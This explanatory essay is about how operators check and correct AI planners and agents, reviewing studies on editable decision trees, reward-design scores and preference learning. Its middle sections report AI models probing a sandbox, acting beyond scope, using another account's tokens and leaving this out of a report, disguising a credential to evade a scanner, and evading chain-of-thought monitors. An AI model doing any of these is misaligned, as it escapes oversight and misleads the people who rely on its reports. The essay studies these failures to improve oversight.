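Operators may be unable to tell these failures from success until something happens. The best time to find one is before the change takes effect. This is simple with a planner, because the software can calculate the new ranking and show it beside the old one while the aircraft keeps its course. Lin and Goodrich's search planner redrew the drone's path as the operator moved the slider, and the MIT operators could compare schedules before accepting one.

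An operator can get more information from the same formula by asking a "what if" question. In the example with airports A, B and C, the dispatcher could ask how much weight flight time needs before A comes first, and the planner would answer 0.5. Adding the useless airport D, which stretched the time scale, would raise the answer to 0.67. The dispatcher would then know that the slider, still at 0.6, no longer selects A.

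Such a preview is good evidence because it uses the same calculation that will later determine the choice. A language-model agent can write out a plan or do a trial run, but these are weaker evidence. OpenAI notes that when it replayed old cases to test its new safeguards, the model might not repeat the same actions, because of randomness and because the reconstructed environment was imperfect. Long tasks also bring up situations that no plan covers. For example, the model that spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox is unlikely to have listed that step in a plan at the start.

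A display of factors and scores shows why the planner chose as it did. It also helps the dispatcher see why Cheyenne still ranks first after a weight has been raised. If the totals changed, the increase was too small, while unchanged totals suggest that the new weight never reached the calculation. If the factor the dispatcher cares about has no column, no setting will help.

Operators can trust the display in this way because it shows the same numbers that the system adds up to choose an airport. A language model can produce a table that looks just like it, with eight out of ten for flight time and six for the hospital. But unless other software then uses those scores to choose the airport, the model may have chosen on some other basis.

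### A teammate whose rules people could rewrite

If the AI's rules are short enough to read, the operator can see what it will do in every situation and change the parts that are wrong. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Overcooked-AI, a computer game in which two cooks, here a person and an AI, deliver as many soups as they can in a fixed time.

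The AI cook followed a *decision tree*. Each branch tests a yes-or-no condition in the kitchen, such as whether the other cook is holding a dish. Each end point, or leaf, gives the probabilities of actions such as fetching an onion. The tree on the screen is the program that runs, so someone who reads it correctly knows what the AI will do, except for the random choice at the leaves.

Small decision trees are hard to train well, so Paleja and colleagues trained trees with 256 leaves and then had software remove every branch that repeated an earlier question or that no situation in the game could reach. This left two leaves in the tree for one kitchen and three in the tree for the other.

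Fifty people took part, ten in each of five groups:

| Group | Type of AI | What people saw between rounds | What changed between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Decision tree | The tree | The person rewrote the tree |
| Self-adjusting | Decision tree | The tree | The AI retrained for five minutes on recent play |
| Visible tree | Decision tree | The tree | Nothing |
| Hidden tree | Decision tree | Nothing | Nothing |
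| Black box | Neural network | Nothing | Nothing |

People in the editing group had unlimited time to add or remove questions, choose different actions and change the probabilities, using up to 16 leaves. Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens and aimed for the highest score in the last round. In the first kitchen, a barrier separated the cooks, so they had to pass items across it. In the second, they could work separately or together. Soups that mixed onions and tomatoes earned more there, and were easier to cook if the cooks passed ingredients over the counter.

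The readable AI started at a disadvantage. The table gives average scores with a simulated partner, before any person had played. For comparison, Paleja and colleagues wrote two simple programs for the second kitchen. In one the cooks work alone, and in the other they share.

| Players | Barrier | No barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 315 | 171 |
| Neural network | 403 | 295 |
| Simple program, working alone | – | 306 |
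| Simple program, sharing | – | 408 |

The tree scored 22 per cent less than the network in the first kitchen and 42 per cent less in the second. Readability may not explain the whole gap, because the network had also trained with a more varied set of partners.

The network kept its advantage with human partners. In the kitchen with the barrier, people's best scores with the network were significantly higher than those of any group with a tree, though several people in the editing group beat the network group's best score in the third and fourth rounds. In the other kitchen, the network again beat the three groups that could not edit, but its lead over the editing group was not statistically significant.

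Editing did help there. People who could rewrite the tree did better than people who could see it but not change it, and better than people who could do neither. The group that could rewrite it also improved significantly over the four rounds, as did the group whose AI retrained itself. In the kitchen with the barrier, no group improved significantly.

These players had a poor teammate, and seeing its tree without being able to change it gave them no measurable benefit. The complaint about NASA's early planner was the reverse, that users could change the weights but couldn't see the reasons for its suggestions.

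The study can't show how much of the gain came from understanding the AI, because the editing group had unlimited time to think between rounds and a tree that scored 171 in training left plenty of room for improvement. A fairer test of editing would start with a tree as good as the network, but Paleja and colleagues could not train one. Not everyone could use the editor. People who already knew decision trees improved more in the second kitchen, and the editor's usability ratings averaged 58, with some above 75 and others below 35.

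People rated the teamwork as more fluent when they could edit the tree than when it was hidden or retrained itself. Their ratings for editing the tree and for playing with the network did not differ significantly, although the network scored higher.

No group in the second kitchen came close to the 408 points scored by the simple program that shared ingredients. The network had in effect learned to cook alone, and its partners could not tell it to work differently. Paleja and colleagues show the same rigidity in an older trained agent. When a person put ingredients on the counter for it to pick up, it stood still for about 80 per cent of the rest of the game.

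An airline could write its diversion rules as a decision tree with 16 leaves. A language-model agent has no such rules to display, so its operator usually has to rely on what the agent writes about itself.

### What an AI's own account is worth

The easiest check is to have the AI repeat the instruction in its own words, as pilots read a clearance back to air traffic control. A reply such as "Soonest airport with an ambulance crew waiting, correct?" would expose a misunderstanding before the aircraft turned. The dispatcher might also realize, on hearing the instruction back, that it isn't what they meant.

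A restatement that only rearranges the operator's words checks very little. It is more useful if it spells out what the AI will do as a result. If told "not Denver, because the runway is icy", the AI might reply, "So I'll also rule out Pueblo, and reconsider Denver if the ice melts." A dispatcher whose real concern was traffic would catch the error at once.

But a model can restate an instruction correctly and still not follow it. The instruction's influence can weaken afterwards, and in the UK tests GPT-6 Astra reasoned correctly that an action was out of scope and then carried it out.

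Reports written after the work have the same weakness. According to Grigera Naón, the model that used someone else's tokens finished the task but left the unauthorised use out of its final report. That omission could have misled the reader even if every sentence in the report was accurate.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. It can reveal more than the report does. The logs of the same run included the model's reasoning about permission. The model that disguised its credential wrote, both in its reasoning and to its user, that it was getting around the scanner.

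Such reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the model's behaviour. Nothing in how a language model works guarantees this, because the model can write a sensible reason for an action that depended on something else, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study explained their choice by praising stockings they had chosen for their position. The candid examples above are also a biased sample. Investigators can easily recognise a violation when the model has described it, so cases where the reasoning was misleading or did not mention the violation are less likely to come to light.

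The latest evidence points towards relying less on these records. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He concludes that such monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors which see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The system card's finding is narrower than his conclusion, because a model's ability to evade a monitor in a test doesn't show how often its ordinary reasoning is unfaithful.

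An agent's behaviour is better evidence than its stated reasons because behaviour is what the operator wants to control. It can also be used to test those reasons. If an agent says it picked Denver "because an ambulance crew is waiting there", someone can run it again with the same information except for the ambulance crew. If it still picks Denver, the crew probably didn't decide the choice. Unlike a human dispatcher, an AI can repeat the decision with no memory of the earlier runs, and enough repetitions will average out the randomness.

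One good result is weak evidence, however. The network that read digits from a grey square gave right answers throughout its training. An agent that always picks the nearest airport will appear to obey "take the soonest" until the nearest one has no ambulance. The test cases therefore have to include some where the instruction and the likely shortcut lead to different airports.

### Noticing in time to correct it

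Each of these checks requires someone to look. Delegation can weaken a person's *situation awareness*, which is their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A dispatcher who accepts a planner's choice of diversion airport may learn only the airport's name, whereas working out the diversion alone would have taught them about the storm, the fuel and the runways. The National Academies committee wanted researchers to measure this risk.

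The MIT results fit this concern. Paleja and colleagues cite earlier work in which a visible decision tree made people more aware of what their AI teammate was doing. In their own experiment, however, a visible tree was not enough to raise people's scores.

An operator who doesn't notice a problem has no reason to use the slider or say the sentence that would fix it. The model that spent another account's tokens did so on 26 June, and OpenAI found out on 25 September during an audit of old runs. Someone could have stopped or corrected the model at any point during the task, but the app worked and the report looked complete, so nothing prompted anyone to look further.

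Companies are therefore building software to help monitor AIs. OpenAI used to check actions individually, but found that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. A person who approves steps one at a time can miss the same problem. OpenAI's newer monitor checks the whole run, and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. In the cases OpenAI replayed, the new safeguards caught considerably more violations than the old ones, and OpenAI judged the violations they missed to be minor.

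OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that the version offered to them can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions. Frequent false alarms can also lead users to overlook real violations. In an invented example, 10 out of 10,000 runs contain a real violation, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags 2 per cent of the innocent runs. The user would see about 209 alerts, of which nine were real. After correctly dismissing twenty in a row, most people would probably dismiss the next one quickly.

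A person can also read an alert and misunderstand it. According to Infobae, Bonta alleges in his lawsuit that on 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was searching for vulnerabilities inside the test environment. OpenAI allegedly took the activity for part of the evaluation and let it continue. If so, the mistake was understandable, because the company was testing its agents' hacking skills at the time.

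Such an alert is easier to interpret if the operator has already decided what counts as a departure from the instruction. The dispatcher, who has 29 other flights to follow, could ask for a warning if the estimated arrival slips by more than five minutes or if the airport can't confirm an ambulance. Either warning would bring the dispatcher back to the flight while the aircraft still had enough fuel to divert to another airport.

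## Comparing what operators say with what they choose

Most checks on whether an AI followed an instruction assume the instruction is correct. If a dispatcher asks for the wrong priority and the planner applies it faithfully, the planner still passes. The main remedy is to compare what the dispatcher says with what they choose in particular cases. Researchers do this with policy capturing, which infers weights from a person's ratings, and engineers have built similar comparisons into tools for designing reward functions.

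### A score for agreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A trajectory is the record of one run, such as one flight or one round of a game. A person looks at pairs of runs and says which is better in each pair. The reward function ranks the same pairs by total reward. The coefficient measures how well the two sets of rankings agree:

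TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The score runs from −1, for complete disagreement, to 1, for complete agreement. Doubling every weight doesn't change the score, and it shouldn't, because the system's choices stay the same.

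Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with a self-driving car. The reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is a style of driving that ends safely nine times in ten and in a crash once in ten, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked, and most people would reverse the two. Four options make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The score is fairly high despite this disagreement because every pair counts equally, however much is at stake, so someone has to look at the disagreements as well as the score.

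The score can also show that no slider setting matches the operator's preferences. Suppose the dispatcher from the three-airport example prefers C (the compromise), then A, then B. With flight time weighted at 0.6, the planner ranks them A, C, B. The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs, which gives a score of 0.33. No other setting scores higher, because a weighted sum never puts C first. If the score is low at every setting, the problem is probably the formula or the list of factors.

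The coefficient reflects only the runs used to calculate it. Muslimani and colleagues recommend runs that differ widely in behaviour, since a set of similar runs can miss a fault that appears elsewhere. The experts studied by Booth and colleagues had this problem when they saw food and water only in neighbouring corners. In the same small game, scores from 12 well-chosen runs closely tracked scores from 1,200.

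Muslimani and colleagues also used the game to test whether the score helps people choose between two finished reward functions. Eleven people with experience of training such systems picked the better one 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93 per cent when they also saw the scores. Adding a chart of which runs were ranked differently raised this only to 95 per cent, though eight of the 11 liked that version best. The "expert" ranking they had to match came from the game's own measure of success, so it had none of the errors a real expert would make.

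### Tuning a lunar lander

Choosing between two reward functions is easier than writing one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a study in which another group of 11 practitioners designed a reward function for a simulated lunar lander, which had to touch down between two flags. The reward was a weighted sum of eight factors, including changes in distance from the pad, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely, and the practitioners set the weights themselves.

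One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better flight in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Participants studied 15 of these pairs to learn what the expert wanted, then adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. After every change, all 11 participants saw the total reward their weights gave each flight, so they could check whether the expert's choice in each pair scored higher. Six of them also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained landers on each participant's final weights and counted how many of 125 test flights touched down with at least one leg on the pad.

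Landers succeeded on average 63 per cent of the time in the group that saw the score and 20 per cent in the group that didn't. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, and the individual results below show why they are so large. Each row pairs one participant from each group, in order of their final coefficients.

| Coefficient, score hidden | Landed on pad | Coefficient, score shown | Landed on pad |
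|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0% | 0.42 | 0% |
| 0.41 | 0% | 0.62 | 100% |
| 0.61 | 0% | 0.73 | 17% |
| 0.64 | 99% | 0.75 | 60% |
| 0.68 | 0% | 0.76 | 100% |
| – | – | 0.81 | 99% |

The 20 per cent average comes from one person who succeeded almost every time and four who never did. If one of those four had done as well as the first, the average would have doubled. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the score helps. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is encouraging, but a study this small can't establish how much the score helps.

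A high coefficient did not guarantee a good lander either. The lander never landed on the pad with weights that scored 0.68, but always did with weights that scored 0.62. The score was better at exposing gross errors. Of the three people with the lowest scores, two had rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad and one had rewarded it for crashing. One of the three could see their score of 0.42 and submitted the weights anyway.

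People who saw the score reported about 30 per cent less workload (p = 0.018, again one-sided). They made 44 adjustments on average and the other group made 50, but this difference means little because the number ranged from 5 to 89 among people who saw the score. Participants could have worked out the score from the rewards on the screen, but seeing it saved them from counting agreements by hand after every change.

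The study tested whether people could match someone else's priorities, as an engineer would have to when setting up a planner for dispatchers. It does not show whether the score would help dispatchers who are unsure of their own priorities.

### Inferring the weights from comparisons

If the comparisons are good enough to test a set of weights, software can also use them to find the weights, and nobody has to move a slider. The usual method is *preference-based reward learning*. It needs a model of how a person's choices depend on what they value, and most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, write it as

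P(A chosen over B) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B)))

where r(A) is the total reward for option A and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. Suppose the dispatcher's real priorities give airport A 0.6 and airport B 0.4. With β at 10, the model expects the dispatcher to choose A 88 per cent of the time. The closer the totals, the nearer the choice comes to a coin toss. The software looks for the weights under which the choices the person made would have been most likely.

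The value of β matters because people make mistakes. If this dispatcher chooses B by mistake, a system that assumes β is 10 gives that choice a one-in-eight chance under the true weights and adjusts its estimate moderately. With β at 50, the chance is one in 22,000, so a single mistake practically rules out the true weights. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating people's reliability did much more harm than underestimating it. They recommend measuring β by asking people to choose according to a reward function the researchers already know. An airline could do this in training by telling dispatchers which priorities to apply.

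Measuring β helps less when errors follow a pattern. In simulations, it improved the estimates for people who thought only about the short term or paid attention mainly to extreme moments, but not for people who were too optimistic about outcomes. With seven real users, it helped when they demonstrated a route using slippery controls. It made no real difference when they only compared two routes, because they did that almost perfectly.

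*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* deals with bad comparisons in another way. Its method, Soft-TAC, chooses weights that maximise the average over all pairs of

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two runs, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sensitive the formula is to differences. Because tanh flattens out towards 1 and −1, a small change in the weights hardly affects the result for a pair when the current weights strongly contradict the person's choice. The software therefore stops adjusting the weights to fit that pair. The standard method keeps adjusting them, and a few mislabelled pairs can cancel out the effect of many correct ones.

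In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers trained a driver to value speed using 1,429 comparisons that favoured the quicker lap. Soft-TAC gave progress along the track a weight of 7.0, while the standard method gave it 0.5. The resulting drivers averaged 271 and 278 seconds per lap, respectively. On the lunar lander, weights learned from the expert's 148 comparisons led to landings on the pad 70 per cent of the time with Soft-TAC and 50 per cent with the standard method, a difference that could easily be chance. The Soft-TAC success rate was about the same as that of participants who had the score, without the dozens of adjustments they made, but the reward function supplied with the game achieved 100 per cent.

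The researchers note that a pair that doesn't fit may come from human error or from a factor missing from the reward function. If the dispatcher keeps choosing a distant airport because it has a burns unit, those choices conflict with the weights on time and distance. If the method ignores them as noise, the operator loses the only sign that a factor is missing.

### Corrections by hand

People who work beside a robot can show what they want by pushing it. Most robot arms give way to a push and then return to their original path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence that the robot's objective function is wrong. They model what the person wants as

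r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

where φ lists features of the task, θ is their weights, u is the force the person applies and λ is the cost of that effort. Pushing is tiresome, so someone who does it presumably has a reason. If a robot is carrying a coffee mug too high above a table and the person presses its arm down, the software raises the weight on staying close to the table. The arm stays low after the person lets go, and also moves lower over a second table that nobody has corrected it for.

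However, someone who presses the arm down may also accidentally tilt the mug, and the software could conclude that they want it tilted. To prevent this, Losey and colleagues update only the feature that best matches the push, which loses some information when a person wants two things changed at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets several pushes together, since a later one may complete or compensate for an earlier one.

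In a user study by Losey and colleagues, participants taught a robot arm to finish its task in this way, and preferred it to an arm that didn't learn. The method suits an operator who can see at once that something is wrong and can reach the robot. A dispatcher's nearest equivalent is to reject Cheyenne and pick Denver, which shows that the planner's weights may be wrong but not which one.

### Choosing the questions

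Software can learn faster if it selects the comparisons. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, set out a procedure for people with no technical training:

1. List the objectives of the task and keep asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both turn out to be ways of saving time.
2. Find something measurable for each basic objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds, then drop measurements that merely repeat the effects of others.
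3. Ask the person to choose between pairs of imaginary cases, each designed to rule out about half of the weights that are still possible.

Suppose a planner has to find out how many kilometres of road a minute of flight is worth to the dispatcher, and the answer lies between 0 and 3. The planner might first ask whether the dispatcher would fly 10 minutes longer to land 15 km closer to a hospital. A yes means a minute is worth less than 1.5 km. If the dispatcher would not fly 10 minutes longer to save 7.5 km, a minute is worth more than 0.75 km. Ten such answers would narrow the range to about three metres. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of factors, or slightly faster.

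The method's weak point is that no dispatcher has preferences accurate to three metres. Because each question halves the remaining range, the dispatcher soon has to choose between options that seem almost equally good, where the Bradley–Terry model predicts the most mistakes. Shi and Knox assume consistent answers. If a minute is worth 1 km to the dispatcher, who gets the first question wrong, the software will search only between 1.5 and 3. Later answers will close in on 1.5, and the software won't detect the mistake, because it never asks a question whose answer it can already deduce. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, since the answers can't contradict each other. Repeating a few early questions would take a little more time but catch some of these slips. Their paper is purely theoretical, so how people would cope with the questions still needs testing.

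### Stated weights as evidence

Comparisons can be used alongside what a person has said. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, keep the stated reward function but treat it as evidence of what its designer wanted. In their example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered, and drives straight in because her reward function has no penalty for it.

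Alice's weights gave good results on her own maps, but so would the same weights with a huge penalty for lava. Her choice therefore says nothing about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(βw · φ̃) / Z(w)

where w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote and w is a set she might really have wanted. φ̃ describes the behaviour that her weights produce on the maps she had in mind, by listing how much of each feature it contains. Z(w) adjusts for weights that would give a high reward to almost any behaviour, and P(w) is how likely w seemed beforehand. As before, β stands for reliability, this time Alice's as a designer. The behaviour on her maps contains no lava, so every possible weight on lava remains as likely as it was.

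The robot then takes the route that has the best worst-case result across the likely weights, and this route avoids the lava. In simulations this worked reliably when the robot could recognise each kind of terrain, and less well when it had to classify terrain from raw sensor readings. The approach also handles factors that Alice couldn't have told apart. If two sensors always gave matching readings during her tests but give different ones later, the robot heads for a target that both sensors detect.

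An airline might choose its planner's weights by testing them on last summer's diversions, so the weights would not account for icy runways. A planner that applied them literally would ignore ice in January, while one that used inverse reward design would avoid it. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such caution can be excessive, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Similarly, the planner might reject an airport with a clinic beside the runway because no airport in the summer cases had one. The researchers expect the solution to be asking the designer follow-up questions. Someone at the airline could explain in one sentence whether the clinic is a reason to avoid the airport.

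### What choices leave out

No record of past choices can supply that sentence. A planner can learn nothing from choices about a factor that never varied in the cases shown, and it can detect a new priority only after the person has acted on it. In the MIT drone missions, the orders changed every five minutes. A planner that learned only from the operators' choices would have begun each period following the old orders, then followed a mixture of old and new for a while. An operator who could say "stop searching and track every target" would have avoided the delay. The order to destroy nothing is an even clearer case, because a planner should not have to propose an attack to find out that it is forbidden.

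Written descriptions have the opposite weakness, even when a language model interprets them. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave a language model an extremely detailed description of the desired reward function and prompted it to write the function directly. They tested this on setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to people with diabetes and driving on a motorway. The resulting function was often no closer to the intended one than a function written without any description.

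Their alternative, EARS, identifies the factors through discussion and infers their weights from choices. Two language models, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator, agree on a short list of measurable factors. For the pandemic, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the restrictions. Software then invents pairs of outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. It selects the pair whose ranking varies most across the weights still under consideration. The two outcomes differ on at most two factors, which makes the trade-off easy to see. Someone chooses between them, the software updates the weights, and the process repeats.

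As measured by the trajectory alignment coefficient, this method produced better reward functions than direct prompting and matched or beat methods that learn from real runs. It did so even when a language model made the choices after reading the same written description that had produced poor results with direct prompting. The description evidently contained more information than the model could turn into numbers in one step.

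However, the choices in these experiments came from either the language model or a formula standing in for a person, not from real people. Many of the imagined outcomes could also never happen. This doesn't affect a formula, but a doctor or a dispatcher might find such outcomes hard to judge.

### Stating, testing and asking

A design for a real operator could use the same loop. The operator states a priority, the software tests it on sample cases and displays the disagreements with questions about them, and the operator revises the priority. Suppose that during training a dispatcher says a minute of flight is worth 1 km of road. The planner adds up minutes and kilometres at that rate and selects the airport with the lower total. The dispatcher then chooses one airport from each of four invented pairs.

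| Pair | First airport | Second airport | Planner's choice | Dispatcher's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 min, 20 km | 25 min, 6 km | Second | Second |
| 2 | 12 min, 18 km | 30 min, 4 km | First | First |
| 3 | 20 min, 10 km, icy | 28 min, 5 km | First | Second |
| 4 | 18 min, 12 km, icy | 26 min, 9 km | First | Second |

With two agreements and two disagreements, the coefficient is 0. Lowering the rate to 0.3 km would raise the coefficient to 0.5, but no rate fits all four choices. The dispatcher's choice in pair 2 makes sense only if a minute is worth more than 0.78 km, and the choice in pair 3 only if it is worth less than 0.63 km. Either the dispatcher made a mistake or something else affected the choice. Software that could only adjust weights might set the rate to 0.3 km, and would then choose the 30-minute flight in pair 2 over the 12-minute one. It is better to show the dispatcher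 pairs 3 and 4 and ask what the planner should have taken into account.

If the dispatcher answers "the ice", the planner gains a new factor. Asking "Would you land on the icy runway if the next airport were an hour away?" can then establish whether ice rules an airport out or only counts against it.

It is safer to start with an open question and then present new test cases. Asking "Was it because of the ice?" suggests a plausible cause, which the dispatcher may accept even if it is wrong. If ice was the reason, the dispatcher should also turn down icy airports that differ in every other way, and accept the first airports in pairs 3 and 4 once their runways are clear. If the new choices don't fit the stated reason, the software should ask again before anyone changes the weights.

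All this takes time, so most of it should be done in training or when preparing preset weights. During an emergency, the dispatcher may be able to answer only one question, and it is worth asking only if the possible answers lead to different airports. If Denver ranks first whether or not ice rules out a runway, the planner can leave the question until the aircraft has landed.
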